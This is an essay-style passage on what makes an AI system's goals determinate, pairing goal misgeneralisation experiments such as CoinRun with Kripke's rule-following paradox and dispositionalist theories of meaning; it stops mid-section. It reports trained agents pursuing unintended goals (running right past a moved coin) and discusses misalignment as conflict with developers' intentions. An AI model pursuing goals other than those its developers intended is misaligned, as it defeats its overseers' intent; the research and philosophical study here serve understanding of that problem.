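# What Makes an AI System's Goals and Rules Determinate: Reductive and Non-Reductive Accounts

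## What does it mean to ask which goal an AI system has?

People often describe AI systems as having goals. The determinacy of goals is the problem of saying what, if anything, makes such a description true. Many different goals fit whatever a system has done so far, and it is not obvious what would make one of them the system's goal. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised an older form of the problem, about rules, in his *Philosophical Investigations*. In 1982 Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein's remarks a challenge to the idea that there are facts about what words mean and what thoughts are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) organizes the subject around this challenge. Machine-learning researchers came to their own version of the problem through experiments.

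### The CoinRun experiment

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network, or agent, acts in an environment, a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) applied this method to CoinRun, a simple video game in which a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the round, and nothing else gives any reward. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot.

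The agent still travelled competently through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to the more familiar failure in which a system does nothing sensible in new surroundings.

An agent that simply moves right will get the coin in many levels, so its success rate alone is weak evidence that it seeks coins. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava and from getting stuck less. They also watched it play, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with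 the coin in plain view behind it.

A little variety in training helps a lot in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In another replication, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that 2% is not a general threshold. In two of its three maze games, ordinary training misgeneralised until the two goals required different behaviour in about 10% of levels. Training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score did better, though not in every case.

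### Reward, instruction and policy

What was the CoinRun agent's goal? The phrase has at least three meanings, and in this case they come apart.

An AI system's goal can mean its reward function, the rule that assigns a number to each step and that the training procedure uses to adjust the network. In CoinRun, we know the reward function because the researchers wrote it. But the reward function is part of the training set-up, and the finished network can act without it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns against assuming that an agent trained to maximise a reward will adopt that reward as its own aim. Often it does not, especially when the new environment differs from the training environment.

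"The goal" can also mean an instruction in words. The CoinRun agent never received one, but many current systems do. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learner for the game Craftax in which the reward, the wording and the learned behaviour are separate. Each round has one goal, chosen from a list. The learner gets a reward of 1 at the step where that goal succeeds and 0 otherwise. It receives the goal's description through a language encoder, a network that turns text into numbers and doesn't change during training. The learner has to work out from experience how the description relates to the game. A designer could therefore get both the reward and the wording right, and the learner could still connect the words to the wrong things.

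An agent could also ignore the words of its instruction. *EVOKE* (2026) concerns language-model agents whose input consists of a goal, the history so far and the available actions. If each situation appears in training with only one goal, the agent can fit its training by pairing familiar situations with the usual next action. For example, an agent at a shop's checkout page should place the order if the user wants to buy now and go back to the cart if the user wants to change the selection. But an agent trained only on buyers can place the order every time without using the instruction. *EVOKE* addresses this by training agents on the same situation with different goals.

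The remaining meaning of "goal", and the most important for what follows, is whatever the trained policy aims at. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that a trained system carries out, and nothing in that mapping is labelled "goal". Langosco and colleagues define an agent's "behavioral objective" as the reward function the agent *appears* to optimise. They contrast this with the "intended objective", the reward function used to train it. They propose "move right" as their agent's behavioral objective.

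*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives some reason to think there is a pattern in what a policy aims at outside the situations it was trained for. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession, and then offered each agent every pairing of 24 objects. Training had not constrained these choices. Yet when the researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Values from the first stage of training also persisted through the second.

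It is harder to predict what the pattern will be than that there will be one. In these mazes, shape tended to carry over more strongly than colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89% of the time. So agents can resolve the same kind of ambiguity in opposite ways, and no one could have predicted which way from the reward or the designer's description of the task.

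The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" when the goal that a developer or user gives a system is a poor proxy for the one they intended, and "goal misgeneralisation" when the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Its example of misgeneralisation is CoinRun.

### How anyone could tell, and what makes it so

The content of a state or symbol is what it is about, and it determines when a belief is true, a goal is achieved or a rule is obeyed. The content of a goal is therefore the condition that would count as achieving it. This condition is hard to state exactly. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, take a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze and ask whether it is after this piece or any piece, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. Would legal ownership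 of the cheese satisfy the goal? Their general puzzle is how to distinguish a system directed at a state described by the propositions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ from one directed at a state described by *p*₁ to *p*ₙ₊₁. Each added proposition changes the condition of success, but the system may never meet a case where the difference shows.

Given two candidate goals, we can ask how anyone could tell which one the system has (the evidential question) and what makes it the case that the system has that goal (the constitutive question). These questions need different kinds of answer. For example, a doctor can tell from an X-ray that a bone is broken, but what makes it broken is the crack in the bone.

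The CoinRun training evidence could not distinguish "get the coin" from "go right", because the same behaviour served both. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls two goals ambiguous over a set of situations if exactly the same policies are optimal for both throughout that set. When two goals are ambiguous over the training situations, a capable agent that pursues the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one during training, but may fail at it elsewhere. Moving the coin distinguished the two goals by revealing a disposition, which is something the system would do in given circumstances whether or not they ever arise. The trained agent was already disposed to run past a misplaced coin before it encountered one.

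That test did not rule out other possible goals, such as reaching the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this too. Their network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than "move to the wall" does, but the critic rates positions beside the wall most highly, so anyone who asks what goal the whole system has must say which part counts.

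Examining agents' internal states has not settled the question either. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, report signs that their CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agent misgeneralised less often than they would expect from a policy that ignored the coin. The coin may have slightly influenced Langosco and colleagues' agent but not Trinh and Nguyen's.

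There are always more candidate goals. A round of CoinRun stops after 1,000 steps, so every run so far also fits "go right for 1,000 steps, then go left". Lengthening the game to 10,000 steps could rule that out, but the longer runs would still fit "go right for 10,000 steps, then go left".

Content is determinate when the facts single out one candidate. It is indeterminate when no fact of any kind does, so that even a complete record of the system, inside and out, would leave the choice open. It is underdetermined when our evidence fails to single out one candidate, whether or not the facts do. Content can therefore be determinate but badly underdetermined, like the contents of a sealed envelope. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models, and that argument is meant to show indeterminacy. So a proof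 that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, like the one Levine cites, does not establish Kripke's conclusion unless behaviour is all there is to having a goal.

It is easy to slide from one to the other. The formal definition in Langosco and colleagues works by inference. It compares how probable an agent's path τ would be if the agent were pursuing some reward *R* with how probable the path would be if the agent were an unoptimised device, and it then ranks the possible rewards by

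η(*R* | τ) ∝ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*).

The last term is the observer's prior, the weight the observer gave each reward before seeing any behaviour. Using a prior is a sensible way to form a view about an agent's goal, but it would be a peculiar account of what having the goal consists in, since an observer with a different prior would give the same agent a different goal. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the difficulties of measurement that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that attributing it to a system only shows how well a formal model fits that system. Even if they are right about measurement, showing that there is no fact about the goal requires the further premise that nothing about a goal could escape measurement. They allow that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence".

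### Reductive and non-reductive accounts

A reductive account answers the constitutive question without using semantic or normative terms, such as "means", "represents" or "correct", unless it explains them in turn. In the same way, the temperature of a gas consists in the motion of its molecules, and one can describe that motion without mentioning temperature. A reductive account of the CoinRun agent's goal might say that aiming at the right-hand end is nothing more than being disposed to move there from a wide range of starting points. An account that said the agent aims at the right-hand end because it represents that end as the place to be would not be reductive, because it leaves "represents" unexplained.

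*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) lists several views on which AI systems could have beliefs and intentions. Dispositionalists attribute these states based on how the system is disposed to act, and representationalists based on what goes on inside it. Those who take the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, attribute them whenever doing so is a useful way to describe the system. Other reductive proposals appeal to the system's choices or to the history that produced it.

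On a non-reductive account, facts about content are real but cannot be restated in other terms. A person can mean addition by "plus", or an agent can aim at the coin, even if what this consists in cannot be described in the vocabulary of physics, behaviour or training. The sceptic, by contrast, denies that there are any such facts.

Choosing between a reductive and a non-reductive account of goals does not settle whether an AI system's goals are determinate. A reductive account may identify goals with dispositions, but the system's dispositions may fit two goals equally well. A non-reductive account allows for determinate goals but does not guarantee that any particular machine has one.

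### Following a rule and conforming to one

The same questions arise about rules, because a rule, like a goal, sets a standard that behaviour can meet or miss. Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that whenever someone does *A*, the action conforms to every rule of the form "do *A* if *C*", where *C* is any condition that happens to be true. The action therefore conforms to infinitely many rules, but one of them plays an important part only sometimes. Following a rule takes more than conforming to it. According to the definition in *Rule Following* on PhilPapers, a philosophy database, something general must guide us, playing a role in producing the action and explaining it, and must also constrain us normatively, so that the action can accord with it or not.

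In training, the CoinRun agent conformed to "get the coin" every time it finished a level. Its behaviour when researchers moved the coin is good evidence that it never followed that rule. But this behaviour doesn't show whether the agent followed "go right" or only conformed to it, because both would look much the same.

Wilfrid Sellars described a case between matching a pattern by accident and intending to produce it, which he called pattern-governed behaviour, in a 1974 passage quoted in Waggish's blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule*. The pattern exists because reinforcement strengthened the tendencies that fit it and extinguished those that did not. This is close to a description of reinforcement learning. For example, the signals of the trained agents in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) fit the rule "encode your own state with this token", although nobody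 had stated that rule to the agents and they did not represent it as a rule.

People disagree about what more rule-following requires. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* holds that signals already form a language game in Wittgenstein's sense when they are used regularly, with public standards of correctness, in a coordinated activity. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule also requires belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

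### What depends on the answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. If no fact settles which goals a model has acquired, some claims that a model is aligned are neither true nor false, and developers would have to rely on narrower claims about how it will behave in particular circumstances. The same issue affects how we should treat AI systems. Ward suggests that trying to control and align them may be ethically untenable if they are persons. Part of the worry about how we treat such systems is that we might frustrate their desires, but a desire can be frustrated only if something would have counted as satisfying it. For example, when an agent jumps at a wall with a coin behind it, whether it is failing to get the coin, failing to get further right, or not failing at anything depends on what,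 if anything, it wants.

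## Why might there be no fact about which rule is being followed?

The CoinRun experiments left it open which goal the agent had, but each new test ruled out some candidates. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presented an argument with a more radical conclusion, that someone who knew every fact about a speaker could still find nothing that determines which rule the speaker follows. He described it as Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, and thought Wittgenstein might not have approved of the wording, so philosophers usually attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

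### Addition and quaddition

Suppose that Maya has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some limit of this kind, because there are infinitely many numbers and nobody lives forever. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and after checking her working she answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5. He agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. What he doubts is that Maya used "+" for addition in the past. Perhaps she used it for a different function, quaddition (or "quus"), which works like this:

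*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise.

If Maya meant quaddition and wants to go on using the sign in the same way, she ought to answer 5.

Addition and quaddition agree on numbers below 57, so everything Maya has done fits both and can't refute the sceptic. More practice wouldn't help, because there would still be a largest number she had added, and the sceptic could make quaddition diverge just beyond it. Kripke admits that the sceptic's hypothesis is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about Maya must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

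Maya might reply that she learned a method rather than working from a list of examples: to add *x* and *y*, count out *x* marbles, count out *y* marbles, push the heaps together and count them all. But this instruction uses the word "count", and she has counted only a limited number of heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by combining two heaps, at least one of which has 57 or more marbles. On that reading, her method produces quaddition. She could give herself another instruction about how to understand "count", but the sceptic could reinterpret that too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, either the instructions go on forever or they stop at one that has only one possible interpretation. In the second case, Maya has to explain what is special about that instruction,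 which is what the sceptic originally wanted to know.

The sceptic grants that Maya has a perfect memory, faultless arithmetic and access to all the facts about her mind and behaviour. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, explains that scepticism about our knowledge of a subject usually claims that our limited abilities can't give us justified opinions about it. Kripke's sceptic removes those limits. If Maya still can't find any fact that made her mean addition in the past, she can't blame missing evidence, and the sceptic concludes that there was no such fact. Her meaning would then be indeterminate, not merely underdetermined by the evidence.

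The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hannah Ginsborg, by contrast, takes the challenge to be about knowledge. Maya's failure to name a fact that fixes her meaning also doesn't show that there is no such fact. She might be aware of the relevant fact without realising that it fixes her meaning, just as people were familiar with water long before chemists found out what made it water. The sceptic therefore has to show that the available facts can't fix her meaning.

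The skeptic asks about the past only because he and Maya need a shared language in order to argue. But if no fact made "plus" mean addition yesterday, no fact makes it mean addition today.

### The facts that Kripke considers

Kripke proceeds by elimination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten kinds of fact that he considers and rejects:

- Past answers: there are finitely many of them, and they fit quaddition as well as addition.
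- Instructions that Maya has given herself: the sceptic can reinterpret their words.
- Laws of arithmetic that seem to hold only if "+" means addition: the other symbols in the laws are open to deviant readings too.
- A mental image, such as a patch of green: nothing in the image settles which new objects it applies to.
- Dispositions to answer with the sum: they run out at very large numbers, include dispositions to make mistakes, and concern what Maya will say, not what she should say.
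- A machine that embodies addition: machines are finite and break down, so someone must already know which function the machine is supposed to compute.
- The greater simplicity of addition: simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses, but not if there is no fact for either of them to describe.
- A special experience of meaning addition: introspection doesn't reveal one, and it wouldn't tell Maya what to do in new cases.
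- An abstract entity, such as what the logician Gottlob Frege called a sense: something would still have to make it the case that Maya's finite mind grasps that sense and not another.
- A primitive state of meaning addition: it is mysterious how a finite mind could be in a state that covers infinitely many sums, and how Maya could know that she is in it.

Kripke's argument by elimination works only if his list of candidate facts is complete, which he can't prove. But the sceptic also has a more general method. Suppose someone proposes a new fact about Maya, of whatever kind, as the basis of her meaning. To get from that fact to addition, we need a principle that pairs facts of this kind with meanings. The sceptic can describe another principle that pairs the same fact with quaddition, and ask what makes the first one right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning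 and Content* (2009) sets out this argument against theories that rely on dispositions. It also concludes that any theory leaves meaning completely indeterminate if it specifies the facts on which meaning depends but not the principle that leads from them to meanings. By the same reasoning, we could not determine a neural network's goal from a complete list of its weights unless we also had a principle that pairs weights with goals.

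I don't think this method defeats every reductive account in advance, because it would prove too much.

We can also imagine a principle that pairs the motion of a gas's molecules with something other than its temperature, but nobody concludes from this that gases have no temperature. Physicists accept the usual principle because it explains so much. A reductive account of meaning could be accepted for the same reason, but its principle would have to exclude quaddition without assuming that Maya means addition.

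Kripke rejects the conclusion that nobody means anything, calling it "insane and intolerable". The philosopher George Wilson distinguishes it from a weaker conclusion that Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts, which is that no facts of the kind the sceptic demands constitute what a speaker means. Kripke tries to save ordinary talk of meaning by appealing to agreement within a community.

### Hume, Goodman and Quine

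Kripke called this the most radical and original sceptical problem in philosophy so far, yet he also compared it with problems from David Hume, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* treats it as strange that he did both. The problems are similar, but they take different things for granted.

Hume asked what justifies us in expecting the future to resemble the past. The sun has risen every day so far, but this doesn't guarantee that it will rise tomorrow. Whether it will rise is still a question with an answer, even if we aren't justified in expecting a particular one. Kripke's sceptic claims that there is no answer to the question of what Maya meant.

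Goodman's puzzle looks more like quaddition. An object is "grue" if it is green before some time *t* and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined before *t* supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and Goodman asked why we should extend one pattern into the future and not the other. He assumed that the two words have different meanings, whereas Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that anyone means green and not grue by "green". When researchers wonder how a trained agent will behave once they move the coin, their question is like Goodman's. The training data fit several patterns, but there is a fact about what the agent will do, and the researchers can find out by running it.

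Quine argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language could conflict and both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and do. He counted only behaviour as evidence about meaning, so anyone who thinks meaning depends on what goes on in the mind can reject his starting point. That reply doesn't work against Kripke, who allows Maya to cite facts of any kind, without "behaviorist limitations".

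### The two conditions on an answer

What would a satisfactory answer to the sceptic look like? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two conditions in Kripke's text.

Under the extensionality condition, the fact that fixes a term's meaning must determine the correct answer in every possible application of the term. If some fact about Maya makes her mean addition by "+", it must make 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, and it must also determine the correct answers to sums that nobody will ever attempt. This condition is nearly uncontroversial. Philosophers who hope to reduce meaning to something else and those who think this is impossible both accept it.

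The normativity condition requires the fact to show why an answer is correct or justified, not only that Maya will give it. If a device would print the sum of any two numbers, however large, its responses would single out addition. But the fact that it will print 125 doesn't obviously show that it *should*. Kripke thinks theories based on dispositions fail mainly for this reason.

However, his wording is loose. He asks that the fact "in some sense" show how Maya is justified, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about what that sense is.

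### Does meaning prescribe, guide or only sort?

On one reading, meaning prescribes: it creates duties to use words in certain ways. Boghossian gave the best-known argument for this. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to green things and incorrect to apply it to anything else. He took this to imply a whole set of truths about how a speaker ought to use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the argument into two claims:

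1. If "green" means green for a speaker, then it is *correct* for the speaker to apply "green" to an object if and only if the object is green.
2. If "green" means green for a speaker, then the speaker *ought* to apply "green" to an object if and only if the object is green.

Almost everyone accepts the claim about correctness, but the claim about what speakers ought to do is harder to defend. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that nobody could apply "green" to every green thing, and people can't have a duty to do the impossible. Daniel Whiting responded by weakening the duty, so that a speaker ought to apply "green" to an object *only if* it is green. But Hattiangadi and Krister Bykvist pointed out that this could be too weak, because it implies only that speakers have no duty to call a red thing green, not that they have a duty not to. Whiting later replaced "ought" with "may", saying that a speaker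 may apply "green" to an object if and only if it is green. This avoids the problem of impossible duties, since nobody has to do everything they may do.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject the inference that if a word has correct uses, speakers ought to use it correctly. They think that "correct" here only sorts uses into two kinds, such as true and false. If someone calls a red object green, what they say is false, but it doesn't follow that they have done something they ought not to do. Whiting thinks that "correct" is a normative word here as elsewhere, and that a duty to use words correctly can give way to a stronger one, for example when there is good reason to lie. Hattiangadi replies that lack of interest can't cancel a real duty, yet there seems to be no duty to apply "green" correctly if neither the speaker nor the audience cares about the truth. Whiting insists that the speaker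 has still violated a duty, though not a very serious one. Claudine Verheggen finds this unconvincing. On her view, the speaker misapplies the word precisely because of what the speaker means by it, so its meaning gives no grounds for criticism.

Verheggen nevertheless thinks that meaning differs from ordinary facts that affect what we should do. Rain gives me a reason to take an umbrella only if I want to stay dry. She argues that meaning always determines something about what a person should do if they intend to say something meaningful, although what they should do depends on what they want. The encyclopedia entry questions this contrast, since someone could want to say something meaningful without caring whether it is correct.

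Other philosophers understand the normativity condition as a demand for guidance. Maya answers "125" because of what she means by "+", and she can cite this as her reason, which sets her answer apart from a sneeze. On Martin Kusch's version, the state that constitutes her meaning must guide her use of the sign, and she must be able to justify that use by appealing to the state.

In *The Normativity of Content*, Boghossian (2003) gave up his earlier claim that the meaning of a word prescribes how one ought to use it. Maya can mean addition by "+", know that 125 is the correct answer, and lie about it without changing what her words mean. Boghossian still thinks belief is different, because understanding what a belief is includes understanding that one ought to believe something only if it is true.

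The lying example makes a good case that meaning by itself only sorts uses into correct and incorrect. But the sceptic can concede this without weakening the argument much. Whatever fixes Maya's meaning must still sort all possible uses, including the ones she never makes, and leave room for her to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difficulty of explaining mistakes doesn't depend on whether anyone has a duty to avoid them.

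### From sums to goals

The argument also applies to goals. Suppose researchers have trained a CoinRun agent on such varied levels that it has taken the coin in every level it has played. One hypothesis is that the agent's goal is to reach the coin. Another is that its goal is to reach the coin in those same levels and the left-hand wall in any other level. Everything the agent has done so far achieves both goals.

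We could test the agent on a new level. If it again goes straight to the coin, that is excellent evidence for the simpler hypothesis, but the sceptic can say that the agent made a mistake, as he said of Maya when she answered 125. A goal is a standard that behaviour can fail to meet, so a single action can't refute a claim about the goal unless we also assume that the agent was pursuing it competently. Alternatively, the sceptic could add the new level to the list and start again.

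Maya's perfect access to the facts was an idealisation, but researchers can come closer to it with a neural network. They can keep a complete copy of its weights and a record of its training, and run it on as many new levels as they like. Having such unusually good evidence still doesn't settle which part of it, if any, makes "reach the coin" the agent's goal.

Boghossian shows that the challenge doesn't depend on a conversation with a sceptic, so it still applies to an agent that can't remember what it used to mean or defend itself. To have content is to have a condition of correctness, and the challenge is to explain how anything could have one. In a later paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that the argument should apply to "anything said to possess content", whether or not it is mental, because the argument relies on features of content and not on facts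 about the things that have it.

His 1989 paper adds that the argument requires something for the content to belong to, such as a state or an event, although this needn't be a sentence or have any internal structure. That is a natural assumption about a person's thoughts, but it is less safe for a trained agent. There may be no particular state inside the network that is its goal, and at least one CoinRun agent showed signs of not representing the coin at all. We could still attribute a goal to such an agent as a whole and ask what makes that attribution true, but we would have fewer places to look for the answer.

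If something has a goal, the sceptic can ask what makes it that goal and not another. But this gives us no reason to think that a given AI system has goals.

The normativity condition transfers less well to goals. Boghossian gives the example of Ebenezer, who wants Al Gore to be the next president. His desire will be satisfied if and only if Gore becomes president, but this implies nothing about what he *ought* to want. The same seems true of an agent's goal. "Reach the coin" divides outcomes into successes and failures without implying that the agent ought to have that goal.

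Boghossian argues that we can't understand what it is to want something without understanding what it is to believe something, because people can only want what they don't already believe to be the case. If he is right, and if belief is subject to norms, then desire may depend on norms indirectly, though he leaves the general question open. His argument may also give us a reason to ask whether an AI system has anything like beliefs before saying that it wants anything.

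### Meaning something and representing something

Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, offers a more direct reason to relax the normativity condition. He thinks philosophers have treated two challenges as one. The main challenge is to explain what makes a word have a certain meaning in a person's speech. People normally use words intentionally, so an answer must show how the meaning guides speakers and makes their use of the word rational from their own point of view. The other challenge is to explain what makes a mind represent one property and not another. Kripke's example is the property of being a table as opposed to a "tabair", which is a chair at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a table anywhere else.

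Reiland argues that the demand for guidance doesn't apply to representation. To act intentionally, a person must already be able to represent what they are trying to do. If all representing were an intentional action, each act of representing would require an earlier one, so nobody could ever start.

A separate puzzle about applying rules supports his point. Wright (2012) distinguishes which rule I follow from what the rule requires of me here. Reiland, drawing on Boghossian, uses the example of a rule to answer every email immediately. To apply it, I have to notice that an email has arrived and infer that I should answer it. If making an inference means following a further rule, I need another inference to apply that rule, and so on. Some steps must therefore happen without a rule to guide them. Reiland suggests giving up the idea that every inference involves following a rule.

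If representation doesn't need to guide, several of Kripke's objections lose their force. For example, it no longer matters that a disposition can't give its owner a reason to act. Reiland thinks we should judge theories of representation on other grounds. He includes theories that appeal to consciousness, innate capacities or the fact that being a table is a more natural property than being a tabair. But he doesn't claim that they all succeed, and he accepts that dispositional theories must still explain how finite dispositions can fix a content that covers infinitely many cases, and how a system can be disposed to make mistakes.

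The CoinRun agent's goal was never put into words, either by the agent or in an instruction to it, so on Reiland's view the question about its goal is a question about representation. We have to meet the extensionality condition. Whatever makes "reach the coin" the agent's goal must settle what would count as success in levels nobody has built, and must allow for levels in which the agent tries to get the coin and fails. We don't have to show that the goal gives the agent reasons, or that the agent could cite it to justify a move.

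Language-model agents that describe their own goals in text are harder to classify. The guidance requirement applies to them only if they use words intentionally. If they do, they must already have some states whose content doesn't depend on guidance.

Words can also help make a goal determinate. Reiland suggests that a word's meaning in one person's speech may come from the public language they have learned. The instruction "get the coin" could likewise get its meaning from English, even if the agent that received it pursued something else. An agent without language can't get content this way. If its goal has determinate content, that content must come from the agent's workings, history or relations to its surroundings, or else be a basic fact with no further source.

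## Can dispositions to behave fix a rule?

Maya has answered only finitely many sums, but she would answer many others if asked. She had never worked out 68 + 57, yet for most of her life she would have said "125" if asked. Reductive dispositionalism is the view that her meaning addition consists in facts about how she would answer. Reiland notes that Boghossian argues that most naturalistic theories of content are versions of this view, including theories on which a thought is about whatever tends to cause it.

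The simplest version, for a speaker *S* and a function *f*, is:

*S* means *f* by "+" if and only if, for all numbers *x* and *y*, *S* is disposed to answer "*x* + *y* = ?" with *f*(*x*, *y*).

On this view, Maya means addition rather than quaddition because she would answer 125 rather than 5. The view also suits AI systems, because a trained system's policy completely describes what it is disposed to do, and researchers can find out any part of that policy by running the system.

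### Sums that nobody could answer

Most numbers are so large that Maya would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to answer when asked for their sum. Boghossian calls such numbers "inaccessible". If the sceptic redefines quaddition so that it differs from addition only for inaccessible numbers, Maya's dispositions fit both functions equally well, which is known as the finitude problem.

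Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are also infinite in a sense. A fragile glass would break at any of infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, although nobody could get it there before it decayed. Perhaps Maya's dispositions also extend to sums she will never reach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian answers that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object, but Maya could answer the huge sums only if she had, say, a brain the size of the universe. Such a brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't give her the potential to be world champion.

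Jared Warren's 2020 defence of dispositionalism relies only on abilities that Maya has. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains how it works. Suppose two numbers have so many digits that Maya would die halfway through adding them. She is still disposed, for each column taken separately, to add the two digits and the carry and write down the result. If we link these dispositions, feeding the carry from each column into the next, the output is the sum. Warren says Maya has a "composite" disposition to give that answer.

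This is a better reply than Blackburn's, but it works only if the small dispositions are the right ones. If Maya slips in one column in a thousand, she has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10,000 columns without a slip. Warren accepts that his solution to the finitude problem depends on a solution to the problem of error.

For a language model, the limit is exact. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens and a window of *n*, the number of possible inputs is

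*V* + *V*² + … + *V*ⁿ.

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 8,192 tokens has a finite number of possible inputs, though that number has more than 40,000 digits. If the software always chooses the most probable next token, each input has one response, and a finite table could in principle list everything the model is disposed to do. The table would not include numerals too long for the window. It would therefore fit addition no better than it fits a function that agrees with addition on every sum that fits in the window and gives 5 for all the others.

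Engineers can sometimes run the same network with a longer context window. This is more like moving the glass than enlarging Maya's brain, because the network stays the same. But some numerals are too long for any possible computer to hold. A model could also add long numbers in pieces if another device stored the results. Warren would presumably count this as a composite disposition of the model, provided it handles each piece correctly.

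### Mistakes

The encyclopedia entry describes a woman called Smith who systematically forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she answers 28. We want to say she means addition and got the sum wrong. According to the simple formula, however, she means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. The error problem is that, on this formula, whatever a speaker is disposed to say is correct, so nobody could ever make a mistake about a sum.

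Some dispositions don't fit any function. In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane imagines a speaker called Gertrude who sneezes whenever she hears "57". A sneeze isn't a number, so on the simple formula she means nothing by "+", however good she is at the rest of arithmetic.

The same difficulty arises for the language model's table. If its entry for some sum is wrong, the simple formula implies that the model means a function for which that entry is right. We could still call the answer wrong given what the user meant by "+", but the model would never be wrong by a standard of its own. On a matching account of goals, an agent's goal would be whatever it is disposed to bring about. The CoinRun agent that jumped against a wall with the coin behind it would then have achieved its goal with every jump.

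### Ideal conditions

The natural repair is to count only the answers a speaker would give in good conditions. People make mistakes when they are tired, drunk or distracted, but perhaps Maya means addition because she would give the sum if she were alert, had unlimited memory and lived long enough.

Kripke thought this appeal to idealised dispositions was circular, an objection Berg (2025) sets out in *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*. With unlimited memory and no lapses, Maya would give the sum if she means addition and the quaddition answer if she means quaddition. So we can predict what the idealised Maya would say only if we already know what the actual Maya means.

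According to Lane, if the dispositionalist restricts the conditions too little, mistakes and sneezes help to determine the meaning, but if the restriction is simply "conditions in which Gertrude answers correctly", the account uses the notion of correctness that it was supposed to explain. Jerry Fodor defended such restrictions by pointing out that scientists constantly say what happens "other things being equal". Martin Kusch replied that the dispositionalist's clauses aren't like the scientist's. Kusch seems right about this, because a physicist who sets friction aside can say what friction is without mentioning the law that it interferes with. The dispositionalist needs an equally independent account of what interferes with addition.

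Boghossian doubted in his 1989 paper that anyone could give one, because what people are prepared to judge depends on what else they believe. Maya might be alert and still answer "130" because she thinks the questioner wants a round number. The dispositionalist has to exclude that belief, along with indefinitely many others that could have a similar effect. But listing those beliefs means listing states with content, which a reductive account can't take for granted. Similarly, a sentence earlier in a language model's prompt can change its answer to a sum, and the obvious way to say which sentences to exclude is by what they mean.

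### Warren's normal situations

Warren tries to describe the right conditions without mentioning meaning, belief or correctness. His account has three parts:

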